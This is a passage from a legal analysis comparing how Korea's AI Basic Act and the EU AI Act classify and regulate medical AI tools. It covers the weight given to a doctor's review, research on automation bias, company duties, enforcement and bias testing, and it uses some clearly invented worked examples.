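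Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, quotes Nils Lölfing, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, who puts more emphasis on device law. He describes the AI Act as a second layer on top of the device rules and advises manufacturers to cover data governance, robustness and human oversight in their device documentation. This is good practical advice on either reading, because one set of evidence can support compliance with both laws.

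The Digital Omnibus, which became law after both commentaries, settled which procedure applies when a system is covered by a product law in Section A of Annex I and also has a use listed in Annex III. The provider must follow the conformity assessment in the product law. The maker of a class IIb triage tool must therefore use a notified body and cannot rely on the internal check that the AI Act allows for uses in point 5. The new rule explicitly covers systems that fall under both routes, which supports Osborne Clarke's reading.

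| Emergency triage tool | Article 6(1)? | Annex III? | Who checks it under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device in class IIa or higher | Yes | Yes, if both routes apply | Notified body |
| Ordinary class I device | No | Yes | The provider |
| Device that a hospital makes and uses itself | No | Yes | The hospital, as provider |
| Software that is not a device | No | Yes | The provider |

The third row could surprise hospitals, because a hospital's own sepsis model may avoid both routes while a triage model that the same team builds from the same patient records is high-risk. Annex III lists triage as a use. In describing what Annex III covers, one paragraph of the draft mentions only triage systems that are not medical devices, while another includes any system in entry (d) to which Article 6(1) does not apply. The second description fits the Act better because entry (d) makes no exception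 for medical devices.

The Digital Omnibus did not settle the start date for a tool that meets the criteria for both routes. If both routes apply, the wording suggests that the tool must comply by the earlier Annex III date in December 2027. If Article 6(1) displaces Annex III, the manufacturer has eight more months. Until the Commission clarifies this, a company that plans to launch a triage device in early 2028 should prepare for the earlier date.

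## Whether a doctor's final decision changes the classification

Most medical prediction tools give advice that a doctor can accept or reject. In Korea, the doctor's role can keep a tool out of the high-impact category, because under MSIT's guideline the seriousness of a tool's effect depends partly on human involvement. In the EU, a device that must be assessed by a notified body is high-risk AI no matter how carefully a doctor checks its results.

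### What MSIT has published and what its officials have said

Article 2(4) of the AI Basic Act does not mention human review, and neither do the Enforcement Decree's factors as the Stimson Center summarises them. The guideline on determining high-impact AI does address human involvement, but accounts of its final version differ on how much that involvement affects the classification.

Lee Keun-woo describes the degree of real human involvement as one of several factors a company considers, along with the severity and frequency of the risk. On this account, a tool could still be high-impact despite careful human review if a single uncaught error would probably kill someone.

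Sangchul Park's *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026) says that the guideline's health entries cover class 4 medical devices and health care services in which medical staff cannot actively intervene. Park, a legal scholar who has argued for rules tailored to each context, concludes that AI without full autonomy is now largely outside the high-impact category.

If Park is right, most tools in device classes 2 and 3 are not high-impact as long as a clinician reviews their output. Park's reading covers fewer devices than the Act, which lists medical devices of every class. The classification of class 4 devices is less clear. Park applies the condition about intervention only to health care services, so a class 4 device might be high-impact even if a doctor checks every result.

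Park's wording also concerns whether staff can intervene, while Lee Keun-woo's concerns whether they actually do. A doctor who could overrule a tool but has approved its last 3,000 results unchanged would satisfy Park's version more easily than Lee's.

MSIT has publicly described the high-impact category as narrow. Park cites a news report from 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect, in which the ministry said that few uses qualified apart from self-driving cars at Level 4 or above, which can drive without a human in at least some conditions. The ministry also said the high-impact rules were aimed at future risks. A press release the next day referred to "minimum necessary regulation". These remarks show how MSIT intends to apply the law, but they do not rule out other high-impact uses or settle the classification of any particular medical device.

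### How lawyers read the ministry's position

Seohyung Lee, a lawyer at Daeryun, writes in *Strategic inflection point for healthcare companies* (Lee, 2026) that the government interprets high-impact AI flexibly in health care and regulates diagnostic aids relatively lightly if they require a doctor or pharmacist to intervene. The column does not cite a specific MSIT document for this, but the claim is consistent with Park's summary of the guideline.

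Other lawyers warn companies not to rely on a human signature. Lee Keun-woo argues that if staff simply copy the AI's ranking, a person's name on the approval line will hardly show that the AI's effect is not serious. If a person can only press "approve", the system's records may show that their involvement was a formality. According to ZDNet Korea, Kang Ji-won said at the November seminar in Seoul that when staff consult a score, someone still has to determine how much it influenced the result, and that the criteria for doing so need to be clearer.

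Both were discussing decisions such as hiring and loans, where the main risk is unfair treatment. Their reasoning should also apply to medicine, since a doctor can copy a score as easily as a recruiter can. But doctors often have independent evidence, such as the scan itself or the patient's condition an hour later, so they have a better chance of noticing a mistake.

### Why review makes no difference under Article 6(1)

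Neither condition in Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act concerns who makes the final decision. The first branch of Rule 11 of the MDR covers software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, so a tool that advises a human decision-maker, such as a doctor, is the typical case under the rule.

If a manufacturer shows that doctors form their own judgment, its tool might be in device class IIa instead of IIb, but it would be a high-risk AI system in either class.

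Whether the Article 6(3) exemption applies to a use listed in Annex III can depend on a person's own assessment, but it almost never covers a patient risk score, because producing the score involves profiling the patient.

The table applies both laws to a hypothetical sepsis tool, assuming it is a medical device in class IIa or higher in the EU and below class 4 in Korea. The Korean results are estimates based on the above accounts of the guideline.

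| What hospital staff do | Korea | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the software starts treatment itself | High-impact | High-risk |
| Approve the software's treatment order with one click | Uncertain | High-risk |
| Examine the patient, check the data and choose the treatment | Probably not high-impact | High-risk |

In the EU, human oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk status. Korea also requires human oversight of high-impact AI, but there the same oversight can keep a tool from being classified as high-impact, which is partly circular. Suppose a company concludes that its tool is not high-impact because radiologists study every scan. The AI Basic Act's oversight duty then does not apply, so if a hospital later cuts the time radiologists spend on each scan from four minutes to one, that duty does not require anyone to restore it. The conditions of the tool's MFDS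 approval may still help, but only if they cover how doctors work as well as how the software performs.

### The case for the Korean approach

A doctor or nurse can have information that the model lacks. If an early-warning score rises because a patient has just climbed the stairs, a nurse at the bedside can see that and wait. If a chest X-ray tool marks an old scar as a possible tumour, a radiologist can compare the image with a scan from five years ago. Software that starts an infusion by itself leaves no chance for such a check, so it is reasonable to regard it as more dangerous than software that makes a suggestion.

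Other schemes for grading medical AI also take its independence into account. Edaily's *AI 의료사고, 책임은 누구에게* (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* that sorts medical AI into seven risk levels by autonomy, automation and scope of operation. Bizhankook's *Beyond Interpretation to Judgment* explains that the American Medical Association distinguishes between AI that assists doctors, AI that augments their work and AI that acts autonomously. Neither scheme treats all tools reviewed by a doctor as equally safe, while Korea's category has only two outcomes, high-impact or not.

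Supporters can also point out that MFDS already regulates these products. According to Park, the Enforcement Decree exempts digital medical products from some or all of the high-impact duties if they comply with their own sector's law. If complying with that law already satisfies most of the duties, classifying thousands of diagnostic aids as high-impact might add a lot of paperwork and little safety.

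This argument is stronger than the one about doctors catching errors because it does not depend on how attentive doctors are. It also concerns duties, so MSIT could act on it without narrowing the high-impact category. A reviewed tool could be high-impact but subject only to the duties that device law does not cover, such as protecting basic rights.

### When approval becomes a formality

Seohyung Lee expects some companies to add a final approval step mainly to avoid the high-impact rules. Lee argues that in a dispute over an injured patient, a court would look at whether the doctor had real clinical control, including whether the software showed enough evidence for a doctor to review its result. In one of Lee's examples, a cancer tool misses a malignant tumour because its training data included too few women of a certain age. The doctor who approves that result may have no way of knowing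 about the gap.

Lee adds that an approval step doctors perform mechanically could count against the company as evidence that its safety system was badly designed. This gives companies some reason to make sure doctors actually review the tool's output, but a court would consider the question only after a patient had been hurt.

The commercial case for newer tools makes thorough review less likely. Bizhankook reports that MFDS has approved M4CXR, software from the Korean company Deepnoid that drafts chest X-ray reports, and that Pusan National University Hospital has signed a contract for it. About 95% of chest X-rays in routine check-ups are normal. Kim Sung-hyun, who directs a radiology centre, welcomed software that could filter these out and write the draft, leaving doctors to review and approve it.

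A hypothetical example shows how hard that review could be. Suppose 50 of 1,000 check-up images show a disease, and the software drafts normal reports for two of them as well as for all 950 normal images. The doctor then receives 952 normal reports, two of them wrong. A doctor who approved all 952 without looking at the images would be right 99.8% of the time, and could work that way for weeks before anyone noticed. A company that advertises large time savings may also struggle to show that doctors still study every image as they did before.

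A doctor's review may not catch some errors. In the ward example at a threshold of 60, staff can examine the 135 patients for whom the tool raises an alert and dismiss the 95 false alarms. But the power to reject alerts does not help the ten deteriorating patients whom the tool misses, because there is no alert to review. Nurses may still notice them during their rounds, but that depends on the hospital's ordinary care.

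The timing of the review matters too. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, spoke at the November seminar about AI that carries out tasks by itself. Jeong said that checking after the AI has finished may be too late to prevent harm, while requiring approval at every step removes much of the benefit of using it, and suggested deciding in advance which actions need a person's approval. A hospital could let software reorder a worklist without approval, for example, but require a doctor to confirm any change in medication.

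In Korea, a doctor's involvement can relieve the company of duties, while the doctor could still be held liable. Kwon Min-ji, a lawyer quoted by Bizhankook, says that under current Korean law, a doctor who approves an AI-drafted report containing a wrong diagnosis is responsible if the doctor breached the duty of care. In October, Korea's health ministry and the World Health Organization issued a declaration in Seoul calling for individual health professionals to be protected from responsibility for defects in AI systems, according to ZDNet Korea's *보건분야 혁신에 AI 잠재력 확인* (2026).

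The same declaration promotes health AI only where humans can supervise it, and leaves final medical judgments to people. This is sensible medical policy, but it creates a problem if high-impact AI is read narrowly to exclude AI under human supervision. If all health AI must be supervised, very little of it will fall into the category.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Automation bias is over-reliance on machine advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms. In a commission error, a clinician follows wrong advice despite information that contradicts it. In an omission error, a clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. Researchers can test directly for commission errors by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

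*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports an experiment of this kind with radiology residents, who are doctors in specialist training. They assessed breast imaging cases accompanied by an AI estimate of cancer risk. The researchers prepared correct and deliberately wrong versions of the estimates. In one benign case, the wrong version gave an intermediate risk instead of a low one.

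The residents chose the right management for the patient in 126 of 150 assessments (84.0%) when the estimate was correct, and in 101 of 150 (67.3%) when it was wrong. Their accuracy on the standard scale for breast findings fell from 72.7% to 62.0%, although this difference could be due to chance. The decline was significant among residents early in their training, while advanced residents' performance was stable.

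These figures compare wrong advice with correct advice, so the gap combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. The residents still managed about two-thirds of the cases correctly when the estimate was wrong. They often resisted the bad advice, but not reliably enough for their review to be treated as a guarantee against error.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* comes closer to isolating the harm because it measured how accurately people read X-rays before and after seeing the AI's feedback. The feedback was a yes-or-no decision and a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that influenced the AI. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

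| Readers | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | +13.4 | −4.8 |
| Students | +13.0 | −9.6 |

Students gained about as much from correct feedback as the whole group did, but lost twice as much from wrong feedback. The overall figures include the students, so the other participants must have lost less than 4.8 points on average.

The results also support using such tools. If the gains and losses didn't vary with the AI's error rate, its feedback would reduce overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong in more than about 74% of cases, or 58% for students. An approved device should be wrong far less often. But this calculation concerns average accuracy, while the argument for exempting reviewed tools depends on doctors correcting the AI when it is wrong. In those cases, the feedback made readers less accurate than they had been without it.

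The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports the same pattern in a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

### Whether experience protects doctors

The best-known earlier experiment found much larger effects, including among experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes the experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures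 were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an earlier chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. A warning in the instructions may therefore do little to make a doctor's review effective.

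The stable results of the advanced breast imaging residents look more reassuring, but those doctors were still in training, and the study does not show how consultants would perform after using a tool for two years. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of AI that detects collapsed lungs, concludes that experience is not a sufficient safeguard. Emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases when they used the AI, which suggests that they too had been missing a lot. The study also notes that junior doctors gain most from correct alerts but can also suffer most from incorrect ones.

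This creates a problem for classifying a tool by whether "a doctor" reviews its output. At night, a junior doctor with many patients waiting may be the one who reviews an emergency scan. A company that bases its Korean classification on expert review should check who will actually use the tool, and should reconsider that classification if it sells the same tool to small hospitals with no radiologist on duty.

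### What the experiments leave open

Most of this research uses simulated cases in which the advice is wrong far more often than a good product's would be. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. Doctors might trust a better tool more and check it less, and so miss a larger share of its errors, even if it made fewer. But they might also learn a tool's weaknesses over time. Short experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger.

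The evidence also comes mainly from images, which a doctor can look at again. A risk score based on 200 items in a patient's record is harder to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The same review finds that explanations do not consistently reduce this deference and can increase trust in wrong advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) argues that researchers need to test such tools in interactive settings before clinics use them, because a doctor in a consultation has to listen, talk and judge the advice at the same time.

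A doctor's presence is therefore weak evidence that a tool cannot do serious harm. This does not mean that human review is worthless, or that Korea should classify every diagnostic aid as high-impact. In the guideline it is now revising, MSIT could ask for better evidence, such as a test in which typical users work under realistic time pressure and are given some wrong results.

Companies can also collect evidence once a tool is in use. Seohyung Lee recommends recording when clinicians review, change or reject the AI's results. Suppose testing found a significant error in 2% of an AI's draft reports, and a hospital's doctors later approve 2,000 of its drafts without changing any. About 40 of those drafts should have needed correction. Unless the software has improved greatly, the doctors are probably not properly checking its work, and the company would have little basis for telling MSIT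 that they are.

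## What Korean law requires of companies offering high-impact medical AI

If a medical tool is high-impact AI, the company offering it must tell users about the AI, take five safety measures, publish the main points of those measures and keep records for five years. A large foreign company without an office in Korea must also appoint a representative there. Articles 31, 34 and 36 of the AI Basic Act make these duties binding. Article 35 only requires a company to make an effort to assess how the tool affects people's basic rights.

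The Act leaves most of the detail to other documents. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* ranks the Act first, followed by the Enforcement Decree, MSIT's notices and its guidelines. The lower-ranked documents are more practical but less binding. For example, Article 34 requires a risk management plan, but MSIT can only recommend that companies follow the details in its notice. A company can therefore organise its plan differently from MSIT's guideline on company duties, as long as the plan satisfies the Act and the decree.

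### Advance notice to users

Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans and has concluded that it is high-impact AI. Under Article 31, the company must tell users in advance that the product runs on high-impact AI. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), which covers the final decree, says the notice can appear in the product, contract, manual or terms of service, on the screen, or on a posted sign. A sentence in the contract and another on the login screen would probably be enough. MSIT treats the hospital as the user, so the company must give this notice to the hospital, not the patient.

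The International Trade Administration advises American companies to prepare their notices in Korean.

A company does not need to give notice if it uses high-impact or generative AI only for its own internal business, or if the use of such AI is already apparent, for example from the product's name or on-screen text. A name such as "StrokeAI" makes it obvious to a hospital that the product uses AI, but not that the AI is high-impact, so a company that relies on the name takes a risk it could avoid with a one-sentence notice.

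Park doubts whether a line in a manual satisfies Article 31, because the Act requires advance notice to the user while the decree accepts general disclosure. A message on the login screen avoids the problem, since staff see it before using the software.

Software that writes draft radiology reports is generative AI, so its provider must give notice even if the tool is not high-impact. The provider must also label the drafts as AI-generated, either visibly or in machine-readable form. Eichen explains that a company using only a machine-readable label must also tell the user once in readable form. An on-screen label is enough while a draft stays inside the software. If staff can download or share the draft, the label must be in the document itself.

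Under a bill that the lawmaker Ahn Cheol-soo introduced in July, the developer would add the machine-readable label and the company running the service would add the visible one, according to Ahn.

### The five measures in Article 34

Article 34 applies only to high-impact AI. The table shows what the maker of the stroke software might produce for each measure, and what the final decree requires it to publish.

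| Measure | What the company might produce | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management plan | A list of possible failures, such as missing small bleeds, with the likelihood, severity and response for each | The main policies and who is responsible |
| Explanation plan | An account of what the software shows a doctor, the main criteria behind a result and the scans used for training | The main points |
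| User protection | Test results, security measures, a complaints channel and a procedure for incidents | The protection measures |
| Human supervision | Rules for when a person should intervene, and a way to stop the software | The supervisor's name and contact details |
| Records | Documents showing that the company took the other four measures | Nothing further |

The company can publish this information on its website or at its business premises, and can leave out trade secrets. It must keep the full records for five years and give them to MSIT on request.

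The risk management plan has to cover risks to life, safety and basic rights. Under the guideline, the company identifies which groups the tool could affect, estimates how likely and severe each harm is, and decides whether to remove the risk, reduce it or monitor it. The company might find, for example, that the stroke software misses more bleeds on scans from one older type of scanner. It could retrain the model, or tell hospitals not to use the software with that scanner until it has done so.

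According to Eichen, the people who oversee these risks should have technical, legal and ethical expertise and work independently of the development team. A start-up with eight engineers and no lawyer would probably have to pay outside specialists for part of this work.

The explanation plan covers the software's final results, the main criteria behind them and an overview of its training data. The Act requires companies to explain results only as far as technically feasible, because developers often can't say exactly why a model gave one patient a high score. They can still describe their data, and a useful overview for the stroke software would give the number of scans, the hospitals and scanners they came from, and the ages of the patients.

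Park argues that the right explanation depends on the kind of AI. Someone denied a loan by an AI system needs to know the criteria, while users of AI that affects physical safety need safety standards, test methods and incident records. This seems right for diagnosis, because a radiologist learns more from hearing that the software misses 9% of bleeds in patients over 80 than from a list of the image features that influence its score.

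User protection is the broadest measure. The company should collect data lawfully, secure it, test the software in varied situations and watch for problems after launch. It should also let users stop using the software, object to its decisions and ask for explanations, and set up a procedure for compensation. Park considers the compensation procedure excessive where the user is a business, because the business's contract with the supplier can already cover its losses. That argument is good for a large hospital with its own lawyers but weaker for a two-doctor clinic, which has much less power to negotiate.

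For human supervision, the developer sets criteria for when someone should intervene. The stroke software could flag an image for a second reading if it is blurred or if the calculated probability is between 40% and 60%. The guideline also includes error detection, an emergency stop, regular inspections and training. Park would assign human supervision according to the risk. Park thinks the organisation making a decision about people's rights should involve a person each time, while the developer of AI that affects physical safety should monitor the system and be able to act in an emergency.

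### How developers and AI-using businesses share the work

A company that develops diagnostic software and sells it directly to hospitals is normally both an AI developer and an AI-using business, because it develops the AI and provides a product based on it to users. It must meet the obligations of both roles. The division of obligations matters when different companies hold the two roles, for example when a Korean distributor sells a foreign developer's software. The table follows Eichen's account of the guideline.

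| Task | AI developer | AI-using business |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Looks at design, data, training and testing | Looks at actual use, including misuse and problems connecting to other systems |
| Explaining results | Documents the model, its limits and its training data | Writes, publishes and carries out a plan for giving users explanations |
| Testing | Tries varied scenarios | Tests the software where people will use it |
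| Handling complaints | Analyses them and improves the software | Collects them and sends them to the developer |
| Human supervision | Designs the stop function and the criteria for intervening | Applies the criteria and keeps the ability to pause or disable the software |
| Records | Keeps its own | Keeps its own |

The decree reduces duplicate work. An AI-using business that has not materially modified the software can adopt the developer's existing measures for risk management, explanation or user protection and count as compliant. It must still arrange its own human supervision and keep its own records.

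Eichen thinks that to adopt the measures, the distributor of the stroke software would have to fit the developer's plan into its own procedures and add to it any risks that the developer could not foresee. For example, if Korean hospitals commonly use a scanner that the developer never tested, the distributor should deal with that itself. Lee Keun-woo adds that a company relying on another company's work must be able to prove that the other company did it, so the distributor needs the developer's documents.

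An AI-using business becomes a developer if it makes a significant change to the AI. According to Eichen, whether a change is significant depends on how much the new system resembles the original, whether its purpose has changed and whether the original developer could have foreseen the change. A company that builds a general-purpose language model into a high-impact triage tool would become a developer. A business that outsources development may also count as the developer if it controls the design closely enough.

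Park finds this less clear, writing that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who takes over the duties after a change of purpose or a substantial modification. Eichen's account is more convincing on the triage example because it cites a specific case in MSIT's guidance. Smaller changes remain uncertain. If a distributor adjusts the stroke software's alert threshold for a rural hospital, the model stays the same but the pattern of missed cases changes, and the factors Eichen lists don't clearly settle how to treat that adjustment.

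Park also argues that the guideline gives companies duties they cannot easily carry out. A developer often has no contact with patients, yet the guideline makes it responsible for monitoring use and collecting feedback. A developer that posts a model online for anyone to download may not know who uses it. Distributors, which are often start-ups, get duties that EU law would give to the organisation using the AI. At the November seminar, Kang Ji-won also said it was unclear who has which duty, according to ZDNet Korea.

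The presidential council on AI strategy, of which Park is a member, has asked MSIT to fix some of these problems by easing the burden on businesses that use AI, simplifying record-keeping and setting out more clearly what developers, distributors and organisations using AI each have to do.

### When compliance with device law is enough

Under Article 34(3), a company that has taken equivalent measures specified in the decree counts as having taken the five measures in Article 34. In November 2025, MSIT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* named the Digital Medical Products Act as one of the laws a company could follow to satisfy these duties. MSIT had consulted MFDS and other authorities to avoid duplicate regulation.

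The final decree kept this approach in Article 27(5) and Schedule 1. Because the exemption Park describes may cover only some of the Article 34 duties, MFDS approval does not automatically satisfy every measure, so a company should check each one against the schedule.

The table compares the five measures with the closest MFDS requirements. It is an estimate based on what MFDS asks manufacturers to provide, much of it in the 2024 draft rule, and not a list of official exemptions.

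| Article 34 measure | Closest MFDS requirement | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management plan | Quality management system, software testing, clinical evidence and protection against cyberattacks | Risks to basic rights, such as unequal treatment |
| Explanation plan | Description of the intended purpose and working principle | Main criteria, an overview of training data and a procedure for user requests |
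| User protection | Clinical evidence, security guidelines and usability testing | Complaints, objections and compensation |
| Human supervision | Usability testing and a qualified quality manager | Criteria for intervening and the supervisor's published contact details |
| Records | Application file and quality records | Evidence for anything MFDS did not ask about |

The overlap is greatest for physical safety. A rule drafted by the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety (MFDS) would require a manufacturer to have a quality management system, including security guidelines, before receiving a manufacturing licence. MFDS pays less attention to basic rights, so the company is more likely to need to do extra work on those rights.

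Park reads the guideline as covering only class 4 devices, and Eichen likewise reports that a device's high-impact status depends on its classification under the Digital Medical Products Act. If that is right, high-impact devices are also the most likely to benefit from the exemption, because MFDS controls class 4 devices most strictly. The AI Basic Act would then add fairly little safety work for the devices it most clearly covers.

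Software that MFDS exempts from approval has no approval file to use as evidence. An insurer's model that predicts illness falls outside device law, and Park's list of exempt products does not include insurance or other financial services. If such a model is high-impact, the insurer or its supplier may have to prepare all five measures from scratch.

The exemption in Article 34(3) covers only the Article 34 measures. The maker of an approved device must still give notice under Article 31, make an effort to assess the effects on basic rights under Article 35, and appoint a representative if Article 36 applies. The exemption also depends on compliance with device law. A manufacturer that releases an update without the required MFDS approval could both breach device law and lose its exemption under the AI Basic Act.

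### Assessing the effects on basic rights

Article 35 requires a company to "endeavor" to assess the effects on basic rights before providing a product or service that uses high-impact AI. According to Park, MSIT cannot fine a company for skipping the assessment or order it to correct its conduct. Shin & Kim list corrective orders as the sanction for Articles 33 to 35 as a group, but Park's account fits the wording of Article 35 better.

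The draft decree listed seven things for an assessment to cover:

- the people whom the AI could affect
- the rights at stake
- the nature and extent of the effects
- how people will use the AI
- the measures and methods of evaluation
- how the company will prevent harm and make up for losses
- how it will carry out improvements

The people affected by the stroke software are patients, and the rights at stake include life, health and equal treatment. The company might find that the software detects 94% of strokes in men and 86% in women. In the assessment, it would then state how many more women could go untreated, what it will do about this and by when. MSIT would not need much of this in a separate document if the risk management plan already covered it.

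The assessment must also consider "AI-vulnerable" groups, people who have difficulty using AI products and services. According to Shin & Kim's summary of the draft decree for July's amendments, these include people with disabilities, people aged 65 or over, people on basic welfare, job seekers, farmers and fishers. Older people matter particularly for a stroke tool because they have more strokes. A company that tested its software mainly on patients in their fifties would need to explain the gap in its testing on older patients.

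Companies have some reason to do the assessment even though it is optional in practice. State agencies and similar public bodies must give priority consideration to products that have been assessed, which could help a company sell to public hospitals. MSIT said in 2025 that it planned to help pay for assessments. Companies can also reuse documents they prepared when assessing effects on basic rights under the EU AI Act or when following ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

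Park objects that the duty falls on the wrong party, because the company selling the software has to imagine how hospitals will use it, while the hospitals know. Park would give the duty to the organisations using the AI, starting with public bodies. The seller could still assess problems in the model, such as lower accuracy for women, but it can't know that one hospital will ignore the software's alerts at night because only one doctor is working.

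### A representative in Korea

Whether a foreign company with no address or office in Korea needs a domestic representative usually depends on the revenue and user thresholds. It also needs one, regardless of size, if MSIT has fined it for ignoring a corrective order.

In the summaries by Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration, the user threshold covers only users in Korea, but the revenue thresholds are not limited to Korean revenue. A medical AI company with global AI revenue of 12 billion won might therefore need a representative even if only 300 million won of it comes from Korean hospitals. A multinational device maker with a subsidiary in Seoul may not need one if the subsidiary counts as its place of business.

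The representative files confirmation requests and helps the company carry out the Article 34 measures. According to Cooley, the representative is also legally responsible for answering government inquiries. The company would have to give the representative access to its safety records, since the representative could not otherwise answer questions about a missed stroke.

### Investigations, orders and fines

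MSIT does not have to investigate every complaint. The 2025 draft decree let the ministry skip an investigation if it already had enough evidence, or if someone had complained for an improper purpose, such as harming a competitor.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, but most breaches do not lead directly to one.

| Breach | What MSIT can do |
|---|---|
| No advance notice that the product uses high-impact or generative AI | Fine the company |
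| No domestic representative where the Act requires one | Fine the company |
| No label on AI-generated content | Order a correction, then fine the company if it disobeys |
| Missing or inadequate Article 34 measures | Order a correction, then fine the company if it disobeys |
| No effort to assess effects on basic rights | Neither order a correction nor impose a fine |

Cooley also lists refusing an inspection as a reason for a fine. Shin & Kim do not, and the summary of Article 43(1) that Chambers published gives only the three reasons in the table: giving no notice, having no representative and disobeying an order.

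MSIT can therefore fine a company immediately for leaving a one-sentence notice out of its contract, but before fining a company that has no risk management plan at all, it must order the company to make one. This difference has some logic, because a missing notice is easy to prove, while people can reasonably disagree about whether a plan is good enough. But it gives a careless company little reason to prepare a plan before MSIT asks for one.

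Cooley notes that MSIT can suspend a service that threatens safety. A suspension could cost a company far more than the fine. If 60 hospitals pay for the stroke software, even a short suspension could cost the company more than 30 million won, and hospitals might not resume using it.

### Whether MSIT will extend the pause

MSIT's pause on most investigations and fines will last at least a year. Shin & Kim say it also covers corrective orders, while Eichen warns that MSIT can still issue them. Both may be right, because the ministry has kept its legal power to issue the orders but will rarely use it if it is not investigating companies.

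The exceptions for deaths and human rights violations matter more in medicine than in most other fields. If the stroke software misses a bleed and the patient dies, MSIT could investigate during the pause. The company would then need to show its risk management plan, test results and supervision rules straight away, and documents written after the death would be far less convincing.

As of 8 December 2026, the government had not announced an extension. That day, Electronic Times reported that the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, had asked for one. The federation argues that fining companies before MSIT has settled the detailed criteria would increase their legal risk and cause confusion. Small firms and start-ups also say they are not ready.

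The federation's argument is strongest for the Article 34 measures, because MSIT is still rewriting the guideline that explains them. It is much weaker for advance notice, which a company can write in a few minutes. MSIT could start fining companies for missing notices in January and wait longer before fining them for other violations. Unless MSIT extends the pause, companies should prepare for ordinary enforcement from 22 January 2027.

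## What EU law requires of companies selling high-risk medical AI

Under Korea's AI Basic Act, a company writes its own safety plans and gives MSIT the full records only on request. In the EU, a company must satisfy a notified body before it first sells a high-risk medical device, and the AI Act specifies in much more detail what that body has to check. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the July changes marked, shows the current duties. They cover the tool itself (Articles 9 to 15), the company's quality management (Article 17) and its work after the sale (Articles 72 and 73), and they start to apply to medical devices in August 2028.

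Suppose a company sells AI software that looks for melanoma in photographs of moles. The software is a class III device, so a notified body must assess it, and it is high-risk under Article 6(1).

### Risk management and testing

Article 9 requires the company to manage risks for as long as the software is in use. It has to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, and update its analysis with data from actual use. It must also consider misuse it can reasonably foresee. For example, a doctor might use the software on a photo of a dark patch under a fingernail, although the company trained the model only on moles elsewhere on the body.

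Where technically feasible, the company should remove or reduce a risk through design rather than rely on a warning in the manual. For example, it could program the software to reject photographs of nails. It adds safeguards for risks that design cannot remove, and it gives users information and, where appropriate, training.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so a provider does not have to solve a hospital's shortage of dermatologists. It must still consider what its users are likely to know, and software for family doctors may therefore need more safeguards than software for skin specialists.

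Before selling the software, the company tests it against measures and thresholds it set in advance, which prevents the company from choosing an easy target after seeing the results. The Act sets no minimum sensitivity for melanoma or any other disease, so the company must justify its target and the notified body must judge whether that target is appropriate.

### A good average that hides a weak result

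Article 10 regulates the data developers use to fit the model (training data), tune it (validation data) and independently check the finished system (testing data). All three sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where people will use the tool. For example, photographs from specialist cameras in Danish hospitals may not represent phone pictures from Spanish clinics.

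The company must look for biases that could harm patients or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce them. In the invented example below, the company set a target of 90% for overall sensitivity. The results show why it cannot rely on an average.

| Patients | Melanomas in the test | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 560 | 526 | 34 | 94% |
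| Darker skin | 40 | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| All patients | 600 | 550 | 50 | 92% |

The software passes, although it misses 40% of melanomas in darker skin and only 6% in lighter skin. Patients with darker skin have so little weight in the average that overall sensitivity would still be 88% even if it had missed all 40 of their melanomas.

With a sample of only 40, the true sensitivity for darker skin could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 74%, but even 74% is far below 94%. The average also depends on the mix of patients. In a clinic where 30% of melanomas occur in darker skin, the same software would find about 84% of all melanomas and fall short of the company's target.

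Article 10 does not require identical results for every group. The company could collect more photographs of darker skin, retrain the model and set a separate target for each group. It could also limit the software's intended purpose to patients with lighter skin. That would make the company's claims accurate but leave other patients without the tool, so it should be a last resort.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

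To find such a gap, a company may need information that has special protection under EU data protection law, such as ethnic origin. Article 10(5) of the AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use this information to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, the EU moved the rule to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. The maker of a class I health app can now rely on the rule too, although Article 4a does not require the maker to look for bias.

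The safeguards are strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The company limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security.
- Only authorised people have access, and no other party receives the data.
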